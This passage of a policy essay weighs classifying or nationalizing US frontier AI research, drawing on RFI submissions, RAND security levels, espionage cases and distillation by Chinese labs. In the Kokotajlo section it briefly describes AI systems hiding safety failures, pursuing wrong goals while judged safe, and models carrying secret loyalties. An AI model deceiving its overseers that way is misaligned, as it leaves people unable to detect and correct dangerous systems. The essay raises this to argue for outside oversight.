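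The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, made a much more demanding proposal. It wanted the government to set up "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of AI chips drawing at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up permits, help finance power plants and give the zones priority for scarce equipment. In return, companies would have to meet security requirements strict enough to keep out foreign states.

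The institute pointed out that no AI training data center had reached Security Level 4, the second-highest in RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights. A site at that level should withstand routine attacks by the most capable states. The institute suggested that the Defense Department build and run a pilot cluster to work out how to reach it. This was a more modest goal than Gladstone AI's, which was for an entire national project to meet the highest level.

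The institute said that models that gave attackers a large advantage in hacking or biology would "need to be kept secure from adversaries". It wanted the government to support open models without those abilities, partly through prize competitions. This is close to Arnold's later idea of matching secrecy to risk. But the institute proposed no new classification rule, and it wanted to make it easier for foreign AI researchers to move to the United States.

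Other groups discussed keeping AI away from rivals but did not prominently ask for classification. MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* called for "restricting dangerous AI proliferation" and for coordination with China. Its summary also lists maintaining American technological leadership as a goal, even though MIRI's researchers wanted everyone to stop. It presents the recommendations as useful to people who do not fear extinction. MIRI may have tailored its case to its audience as much as the companies did.

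The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) promised ways to "deny advantages to adversaries", which could equally mean secrecy or chip controls. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) described today's AI as "fundamentally insecure and unreliable", which is a reason for higher standards whether or not the work is secret.

Ball (2025), a private citizen, came closer to proposing state secrecy. He argued that AI companies could not keep out foreign spies alone, and he wanted the government to learn the details of the most advanced projects and put counterintelligence measures "around and within them". He also thought the country should spend the next one to three years reconsidering whether companies should publish frontier weights and code at all. He wanted a large government AI effort for the expertise officials would gain,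 though he doubted it could match the best private work. He did not mention classification, but someone else may have in one of the more than 10,000 submissions.

### What the White House adopted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan does not propose classifying frontier models or private AI research, or nationalizing AI developers. The administration sided firmly with Meta and Andreessen Horowitz on open weights. It argued that start-ups could build on open models without depending on a single supplier, and that businesses and agencies could run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also hoped that American open models would become the standard in much of the world. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

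In the plan's very short passage on protecting AI innovations, the White House told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with leading developers against hackers, disloyal insiders and other threats. CAISI is the Commerce Department's testing center, known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. The White House set no minimum level of security and no penalty for companies that did not cooperate.

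The Action Plan was more specific about data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. Because these would hold some of the government's most sensitive data, they had to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and agencies were to write new technical standards for them with help from industry. Anthropic had asked for standards covering AI data centers in general. The plan's narrower scope matters whenever an agency uses a commercial model, since the developer probably keeps the same weights, or very similar ones, in its ordinary data centers, where a spy could try to steal them instead.

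The companies got most of what they wanted on testing. Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also check models from rival countries for security flaws and foreign influence, as OpenAI had suggested. The White House did not adopt Anthropic's suggestion to make testing compulsory if the evidence warranted it.

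| Request | Who made it | What the White House did |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Institute for Progress | Adopted, in partnership with developers |
| Support for open weights | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Adopted |
| Sharing of threat intelligence | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Changed: a new sharing center, mainly for critical infrastructure |
| Security standards for AI data centers | Anthropic | Narrowed to military and intelligence use |
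| Strict security in return for federal help | Institute for Progress | Narrowed to keeping adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure |
| Faster clearances for AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Not taken up |
| Export limits on certain weights | Anthropic | Not taken up |
| Second thoughts about open weights | Ball | Rejected |

The plan's export measures covered chips and chipmaking equipment. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have restricted exports of some unpublished model weights too, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it was dropping the rule. OpenAI also failed to get federal protection from state laws. Instead, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration would consider a state's approach to AI regulation when awarding federal money.

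Anthropic welcomed the plan in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* and noted that many of the recommendations matched the company's own. It still wanted strict export controls and rules requiring developers to be open about how they build AI.

IAPP's *AI in every home* explains that the plan did not bind federal agencies, unlike three executive orders that President Trump released with it. One sped up permits for data centers, one promoted exports of American AI, and one concerned political bias in the AI that agencies buy. None of the orders dealt with secrecy, and the administration had a strong reason not to classify American AI because it was trying to sell it around the world.

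### The case for help without classification

The companies never made a full argument against classification in these submissions, but their requests together form a reasonable position, which is that a company can benefit from the government's help with security while its research remains unclassified. The government knows things about foreign spies that a company cannot find out, employs people who are very good at breaking into networks, and can search records that private employers never see.

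*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes how such help might work. The government and developers could write security standards together and share intelligence about threats. Developers could also get more access to existing government services for vetting staff and for testing networks by attacking them.

A government can lend its vetting and its hackers to a private firm, which answers a good part of Aschenbrenner's case for state control. The threat of prison doesn't depend on classification either, since prosecutors charged the man accused of taking Google's unclassified AI code.

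This kind of help would also disrupt research much less. A company needs some staff with clearances to read classified warnings and act on them, but the people designing new models, many of them born abroad, would not need clearances.

Classifying frontier models would also conflict with OpenAI's goal of having as much of the world as possible build on American AI, which it called "winning diffusion", because a company can't sell a model widely abroad if only cleared Americans may use it. Agencies could start sharing warnings almost immediately, whereas classifying private research would require a new law and probably a long fight over free speech.

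### Leaving security to companies in a hurry

A company can turn down voluntary help, or accept a warning and then do little about it. The Institute for Progress argued that developers were racing one another, and that any firm spending enough to stop China's best state-backed hackers risked falling behind. It called this a market failure. Aschenbrenner had made the same point about precautions that slow a single lab.

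Mitch and colleagues largely agree. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed specialists, and compared four ways to make AI companies more secure:

| Approach | Who is covered | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
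| Approval for federal use | Companies that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Companies that join | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | Companies that choose to take part | Low | Light |

The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, but they are awkward for OpenAI and Google because most of what they requested falls in the bottom row. The White House's brief passage on protecting AI innovations falls there too. Mitch and colleagues think collaboration could improve protection in particular areas, but they expect security to remain uneven across the industry.

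The companies proposed rewarding firms that take part. OpenAI suggested contracts and legal protection, and Anthropic suggested making better security a condition of selling to the government. These incentives might work for a firm that depends on federal sales, but they would have less effect on one that earns nearly all its money from other customers. Such a firm could decline to take part if the conditions were too strict.

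The Institute for Progress had a better reply: attach the conditions to things every large developer needs, such as permits and electricity. Good security would then help a company build faster. If that failed, Congress could make the standards compulsory. Under the strictest of the RAND options, a regulator would inspect data centers, send government hackers to test them, and suspend the operations of companies that did not comply. Mitch and colleagues believe this could protect models against hostile states, though at a high cost to the industry.

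None of these measures requires the government to classify the research or own the company. The objection is therefore a strong one against purely voluntary help but a much weaker argument for secrecy. Security rules would not satisfy everyone who wants secrecy, because a company that an inspector has made lock up its weights and watch its staff could still publish a valuable training method, and only a rule about disclosure would stop it.

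## The case against secrecy

A rule against disclosure would keep training methods from China, but it would also limit what researchers could tell the public, scientists elsewhere and perhaps members of Congress. Critics object that this would entrench a few favored companies and hide the most dangerous work from people who might notice a mistake. Many also reject the comparison with the atomic bomb that advocates of secrecy rely on heavily.

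### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

In early March 2024, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla argued on X about openness in AI. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly because it no longer published its work, and Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company. Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project, and wrote that AI was "more serious for national security" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

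Andreessen replied that if AI in 2024 really was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI would need rigorous vetting, constant surveillance of its staff, and armed guards at its buildings around the clock. He thought its actual security was so poor that Chinese spies could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he assumed that Beijing was already downloading all American AI research every night. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes his mock conclusion that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized". Andreessen then called every part of this absurd. He wrote that AI was math, not nuclear weapons, that companies of any size and open-source developers should be free to work on it, and that the government should not nationalize AI companies, formally or in effect.

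The joke contains a serious argument. Khosla compared AI to a weapons secret but was content for a private company to keep it. If the company can't protect its research, secrecy keeps the work from American academics and start-ups while foreign spies read it anyway, so the country gains little. Khosla largely accepted the point about security. He replied that the government should give cyber protection to all developers of leading models and require them to take it. He did not ask for classification or public ownership, so his position is closer to compulsory security standards than to a Manhattan Project.

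Andreessen also doubts that secrecy improves security. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024), he described two schools of computer security. One hides a program's source code so that attackers cannot look for its flaws, and the other, which he favors, publishes the code so that more people can find and fix the flaws.

This argument works well for the software that surrounds a model, but less well for the weights. When somebody finds a flaw in an open program, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it. But if an open model turns out to be able to help design a pathogen, the developer cannot remove that ability from copies on other people's computers, and the most worrying users would not install a fix.

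### The disputed meetings of 2024

Two months after mocking the idea of a secret government AI project, Andreessen met Biden administration officials who, by his account, took it seriously. That November, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had described plans for "full government control" of AI through a few large, closely regulated companies, and had advised him not to bother with start-ups (transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*).

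Andreessen told a more striking version to the journalist Bari Weiss in December, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He had been a small early investor in the outlet. He said that when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public, the officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and taken them out of the research community. They told him it would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if it decided it needed to. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the meetings played a key part in his decision to endorse Donald Trump.

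The public evidence for this exchange is mainly Andreessen's own recollection, and he had told a milder version before. In July 2024 he and his business partner Ben Horowitz said they had met officials including Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. According to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the two men described officials who believed that only a few companies could field the largest models. That belief may only be a forecast about cost, but an investor in start-ups could easily hear it as a threat. Techdirt also points out that Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, a large company.

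Weiss later asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the story, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman disputed it. TechCrunch reported that he had been in meetings with the administration and had heard nothing of the kind. He was not a neutral witness either, because his company would presumably have been one of the few favored companies.

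Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, defended the administration's broader record in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. In Klein's summary of Buchanan's position, the government had done very little to hold AI back, had kept everything voluntary and had asked companies only to share safety data. Buchanan added that officials should understand what they are doing before they act. These remarks do not establish what anyone said in a particular meeting.

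The story resurfaced in March 2026, when David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded "True" to a clip of the interview. He added that Biden's AI staff later worked for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that his post drew nearly 60 million views. But Sacks had not worked for the Biden administration, so his endorsement of the story adds little evidence for it.

What that administration published was much milder than what Andreessen described. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, issued a report on open weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the chapter on policy, compares three approaches to powerful general-purpose models:

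| Approach | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights | Harder for rival states to build on American models, or for others to misuse them for biological weapons | Less outside inspection, slower safety research, talent and investment moving abroad |
| Monitor risks and be ready to act | Time to build expertise, and rules aimed at specific dangers | Expense for the government, reporting burdens for companies |
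| Accept or promote openness | Cheap access for small firms and academics | Little ability to see or stop new dangers |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration said restricting open-weight models would do little if other countries capable of building similar models kept publishing theirs. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that point, but wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be able to step in.

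President Biden's national security memorandum on AI followed in October. It directed intelligence agencies to help protect American developers from foreign spies, made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, and backed a program that gives academics and small businesses computing power. That program would fit poorly with a plan to leave the field to a few large companies. Neither document proposes classifying private AI research, although the memorandum has a classified annex.

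Published policy can't prove what officials said in private. But even in Andreessen's telling, they described a step the government would take only if it decided it had to, and NTIA was also keeping the option of restrictions open. Andreessen and the officials may both be remembering the same conversation honestly, if they were explaining what the government could do and he heard a plan. The officials would also have needed a new law to classify privately funded research.

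### Who checks the people in charge

Safety researchers have a different objection, that secrecy leaves fewer people able to catch mistakes in judging whether a new model is safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He argues against secrecy in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that companies already announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to hide AGI for longer because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and officials who might shut them down. Meanwhile, he expects them to use it to build even more powerful systems. A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials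 would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks company leaders would tell the president even if their motives were bad. If they didn't tell him and an employee went to the White House, he might close the project. If they told him early and asked for help keeping the technology from China, he would see the same employee as a traitor. The president would probably lack the technical knowledge to judge the safety evidence himself, and every outside expert he consulted would be another possible leak.

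Kokotajlo fears safety failures that the AI tries to hide, because engineers can fix the ones they notice. If the AI were more capable than its makers and trusted with wide access, one hidden failure could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried development to produce several. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals but that the people in charge believe is safe. If they happened to get the goals right, those few people would still control the AI and could use it to take over the government.

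He once believed that openness would set off a race that the most reckless developer would win. He changed his mind because he concluded that the race was happening anyway, and that China's leaders would learn about a secret American project whether or not the American public did. He points out that officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

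Kokotajlo does not want to publish everything. He would keep the weights secure, and he proposes that companies:

- publish their best internal results on tests of ability, once models pass a certain level
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally
- publish a "safety case", a full argument for why their work does not endanger the public, and invite comments
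- let employees criticize that argument in public without asking permission

He admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner this way, but expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the models. He is not confident in the details. The harm may be larger than he allows, because a lab that learns a rival has reached some ability will know it is achievable and may try harder to get it.

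Aschenbrenner trusted courts, Congress and the armed forces to restrain a president, but they can do so only if they know what is happening. Confirming a project's leaders, as he wanted the Senate to do, would not by itself let senators see the test results. Common Dreams makes a related complaint that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among atomic scientists. It says the need to beat Nazi Germany kept them working after that threat had largely subsided. People inside a secret AI project might also be among the last to learn that the race had changed.

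Private ownership does not prevent secrecy. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Charlotte Stix, who works on AI governance, called companies' internal and often private AI development a serious threat to society. Classification would make this secrecy harder to break, because an employee who told outsiders about a dangerous model could go to prison.

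### Publishing all the research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went much further with *Plan A*, its recommendation for how the United States should handle superintelligence. The United States and China would agree to regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither had to cut corners for fear of the other. The agreement would depend on "total research transparency". Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that a company's researchers could run. Only the weights, customers' data and a little other sensitive information would stay hidden, and even the researchers could not see the weights.

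Ajeya Cotra had a practical reason to like this. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had just spent months on a public report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Each of METR's questions needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything that looked odd. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of it. When the group was able to talk to more people, those people raised considerations the group had missed.

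Under Plan A, outsiders would not have to know in advance what to ask. Cotra thinks it would become almost trivial to check whether a company followed a rule, because researchers at competing companies could look and complain immediately. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that governments and armies depend on.

She calls the plan "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system in which independent auditors see more than the public does, and is especially keen on placing assessors inside companies. She still thinks anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust these systems.

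Critics who fear superintelligence as much as the AI Futures Project does have also attacked the plan, for opposite reasons. One argued, much as MIRI's researchers do, that limiting giant data centers is not enough without limiting research too. This critic would let only vetted researchers learn advanced methods, but would permanently place Chinese officials in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones, so that the two countries shared secrets they kept from the rest of the world.

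Plan A accepts that any covert project would immediately get new methods, so it proposes slowing the search for them. Companies that cannot keep a discovery to themselves have less reason to look for one, and regulators would steer progress toward larger training runs and techniques that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises. This may well reduce commercial research, but academics have long published AI discoveries without expecting to profit from them, and Plan A would leave them free to continue.

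Plan A's bigger limitation for Washington's current choice is that it starts with a deal between the United States and China. If both countries open their labs, each gives something up but learns about the other's work. If the United States opened its labs alone, China would get the research and Washington would learn nothing new about China. Plan A therefore supports negotiating, but it does not show that, without an agreement, the US government should want its companies to publish everything.

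### Safeguards inside a closed project

A government might also build a closed project and try to compensate for its secrecy with internal safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, describes how to do this, based on interviews with specialists. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development.

Her first concern is that bad news should reach the top quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the project scaled up its training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president since 1959. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous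 by having someone else argue their case, and somebody would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it.

Under other safeguards, Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of a new model or an expansion of what existing models may do. Both junior staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not be assessing their own work. Another group would plan for crises such as the theft of model weights, an attack by a rival or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

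| Arrangement | Who learns what the model can do | Who sees the research |
|---|---|---|
| Closed project with internal safeguards | Project leaders, auditors and risk monitors | Project staff and their overseers |
| Outside auditing | Auditors, and the public after redactions | Auditors, in part |
| Kokotajlo's compromise | The public | The public sees the safety arguments; outside researchers can study the models |
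| Plan A | Everyone | Everyone |

These safeguards would fix much of what Kokotajlo describes. The project would have a board with powers from Congress, which the Manhattan Project lacked, and whistleblowers would have somewhere to go besides the press. The safeguards would do less to increase the number of people thinking about the work. Everyone who checked it would still need the project's permission to see it, and would probably share many of the project's assumptions. The board would also need to stay independent of a president who badly wanted the project to succeed, perhaps during a confrontation with China.

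### What the nuclear comparison has to show

Khosla, Andreessen and Kokotajlo all cited the Manhattan Project in their arguments but drew different lessons from it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) says that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has become the dominant analogy in government speeches, policy debates and the press. She thinks it is misdirecting AI policy.

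Rebecca Gibbons does find the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because she thinks one person holds too much responsibility in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, a power that worries most Americans in polls and has led members of Congress to propose limits. The head of an AI company can likewise decide, more or less alone, to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people.

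A nuclear weapon kills directly and within the hour, while an AI model causes harm later, when many people use it to attack infrastructure, manipulate markets or develop biological weapons. Nuclear policy has never had to deal with the public release of a general capability that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time and space to deal with many such threats, but the nuclear analogy tends to direct attention to a race for one decisive weapon.

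Defenders of secrecy can accept nearly all of this, because their case depends on disclosure causing grave, irreversible harm, not on AI killing in the way a bomb does. The comparison with nuclear weapons holds up fairly well on that point, since a model's abilities are harder to contain once its weights are public than a warhead in a silo. Andreessen's remark that AI is only math doesn't weaken their case much either, since calculations about a warhead can also be born secret.

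Classification and nationalization also require a government that can obtain the knowledge and keep control of it, which is harder now than in the 1940s. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, wrote that it was too late for governments to monopolize AI. The main developers, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector, unlike in the Manhattan Project. Writing about the Genesis Mission, the South China Morning Post similarly called the American state a "tenant" where it had once been the owner. A new law could change who makes the decisions about AI, but the government would be taking over secrets from companies that already sell products based on them. It also could not hide the project's existence, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* predicted that rivals would sabotage it.

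Secrecy also works only if a rival without the secret is stuck, or at least badly delayed. The atomic bomb is weaker evidence for this than people tend to assume, because a shortage of materials, as well as ignorance, held other countries back. With AI, a lot depends on how quickly insights leak and how often rivals find them independently.

Finally, the comparison with the Manhattan Project counts against secrecy because AI researchers understand less about what they are building than the physicists did. Physicists had worked out the essential principles of fission before the project began, and much of what remained was engineering. When some of them worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, they could do the calculations and conclude that it was safe. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what goals a training run will produce. Kokotajlo contrasts them with SpaceX engineers,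 who have well-tested laws of physics and detailed simulations and still lose rockets. AI research therefore has more to gain from outside criticism, and a secret project would give up more of that criticism than Los Alamos did.

The comparison therefore supports securing dangerous weights better than it supports classifying the research. The historian Adam Tooze raises a broader doubt in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He argues that people choose historical analogies that quietly reassure them, and that the nuclear arms race is the story of a danger that governments managed and a Cold War that the West won. A government that models its AI policy on that story may assume it will have as much time and luck.

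## Would secrecy keep AI advances from rival states?

State secrecy can preserve an American lead in AI only if it stops spies who would otherwise succeed and if rivals can't quickly get the same results in other ways. It is fairly clear that spies could succeed against current company defenses, since even Anthropic accepts that its own are not built to stop a capable state. The second condition is a bigger problem for advocates of secrecy, because Chinese developers have also learned from published research, their own experiments and the answers of American models that anyone can pay to use.

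### RAND's five security levels

Most arguments about AI security use a scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. RAND applied the same five groups of attackers to algorithmic insights in 2026:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
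| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

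The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for the argument about China, because at level 4 governments replace criminals as the main threat. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out level 4 operations more than 100 times a year. China could aim a few of these at AI companies without giving up much else.

RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that some of the components RAND suggests for this level do not exist yet, including tamper-resistant hardware designed for AI models. RAND also wants strong limits on who supplies the software, but researchers at a frontier lab use many programs.

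### Insights that people carry around

RAND wants companies to keep weights off laptops from level 2 upward, but this isn't practical for insights. RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, mostly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to steal an insight. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation and learning from former employees.

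The specialists worried most about human spying and careless talk. They also thought some methods, such as using exposed passwords, would work even for an amateur.

RAND's main remedy is to divide the research into compartments so that few people know all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with code words and lists of authorized people. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, staff have to report their relationships, and the company plants false information to identify leakers. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work ends, and some staff might live on site. This last level could prevent some discoveries, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

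RAND thinks companies might need government help to reach levels 4 and 5, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that private firms alone cannot keep out a determined state. But RAND takes no position on which insights to keep secret.

Some insights are visible in the product. RAND gives the example of the reasoning model, an idea that outsiders can notice and work out for themselves. Classifying the training method would not hide the fact that it works, and competitors who know it works can search for it with much more confidence. To hide that fact, a government would have to keep the model off the market.

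RAND also notes that a thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight. China has capable engineers and a good deal of computing power, so it could use many of the insights it stole. Some would stay valuable for years. For example, a rival that had learned early how to train models on human ratings of their answers could have improved every later model it built. Other insights lose their value within weeks because someone else finds them or a better method replaces them.

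### Where the companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (relayed in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3 and that this was well below what defending against China required. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story.

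The exact level matters less because Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws. It said no frontier developer could stop such attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic had removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard had to cover. Before that, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

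More than two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, a capable state could probably still steal from a leading American lab. The labs also have more to steal, including unpublished findings about weaknesses in encryption (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). None of this shows that a state has succeeded in stealing from them.

### Known thefts and leaks

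The clearest case of theft involves Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited. From May 2022 into spring 2023, Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files to his personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files mostly described Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them together, so this was not a theft of model weights, but it shows that one employee with ordinary access could take valuable material for about a year.

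The other public incidents have been less serious or have had no known connection with a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes several of them. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of its Mythos model through a badly configured website system, and later that month it exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April a group of unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release.

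In September 2026, researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. They came from the security firm Hacktron AI and reached OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that the break-in was part of a program that invites outsiders to look for flaws. A foreign agency could also have bought access to the same Claude models.

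These cases are a stronger argument for better security than for classification. A company can restrict a contractor's access or fix a misconfigured website without changing who may legally know about its research. A classification rule would have added criminal penalties for leaking, but these probably would not have prevented an accident.

A state's successful espionage may never become public. The public record is consistent with both the extensive Chinese espionage that Harris and Harris allege and very little espionage, so a government can't use it to estimate how much theft secrecy would prevent.

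### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without breaking into a company's systems. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities at a much lower cost, without containing its weights.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that seven China-based labs had done this to Claude on an industrial scale. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they used fake accounts, networks that disguised where requests came from, and conversations collected from other users. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms were helping to supply data that Chinese developers train on.

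Anthropic competes with these labs, and the committee wanted Congress to act against them, so both had reasons to emphasize copying. But their basic claim is plausible, and it weakens the case for classifying research, because a rival could still buy answers from the finished product even if a company moved its researchers into a SCIF and guarded its weights perfectly.

Companies can block suspicious accounts, but they have no complete defense. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting sensitive information from an AI system that is online. Researchers had already recovered pieces of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it requests. A government that wanted to stop all such copying would have to withdraw the best models from sale or sell them only to vetted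 customers.

A country that relied entirely on distillation would stay behind, because a model has to exist before it can be copied. Chinese labs also have their own methods, which they can combine with the abilities they copy.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the United States' AI lead over China at well under a year. Early in the year, the blogger jhallard estimated it at about seven months in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* In June, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said it was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Zimmermann (2026) wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

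These figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap could be larger. The security expert Alex Stamos warned in the same Axios article that Chinese labs may also have stronger unreleased models. Others told Axios that good test scores do not mean China has solved its shortage of computing power.

A short gap between American and Chinese AI isn't enough to show how much secrecy would help, because it reflects theft, distillation, published work, differences in chips and independent discovery. Advocates of secrecy can cite it as proof that American discoveries leak almost immediately, while opponents can cite it as proof that Chinese researchers would find most of them anyway. Stopping theft could open up a lead of years if theft accounts for most of China's progress, but it might add a few months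 if Chinese labs mainly combine public methods with good engineering.

DeepSeek is some evidence for the second reading. RAND notes that its models rivaled leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of new techniques and partly because of distillation. This comparison may overstate DeepSeek's efficiency, since its often-quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the computing for one final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Even so, American secrecy rules could not have withheld the techniques that DeepSeek's researchers developed themselves.

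### What Soviet spies took

The Manhattan Project tried hard to keep its work secret. According to AI Frontiers, the town of Los Alamos appeared on no map, and families arrived there under code names. Staff could discuss their work only with close colleagues and had to report contact with outsiders. At its peak, the project employed nearly 129,000 people, most of whom knew very little about its purpose.

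Soviet intelligence got the design of the plutonium bomb despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave a detailed description to a Soviet courier by June 1945. He had authorized access because the British authorities had vetted him and the Americans accepted their judgment. The physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed on information separately. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

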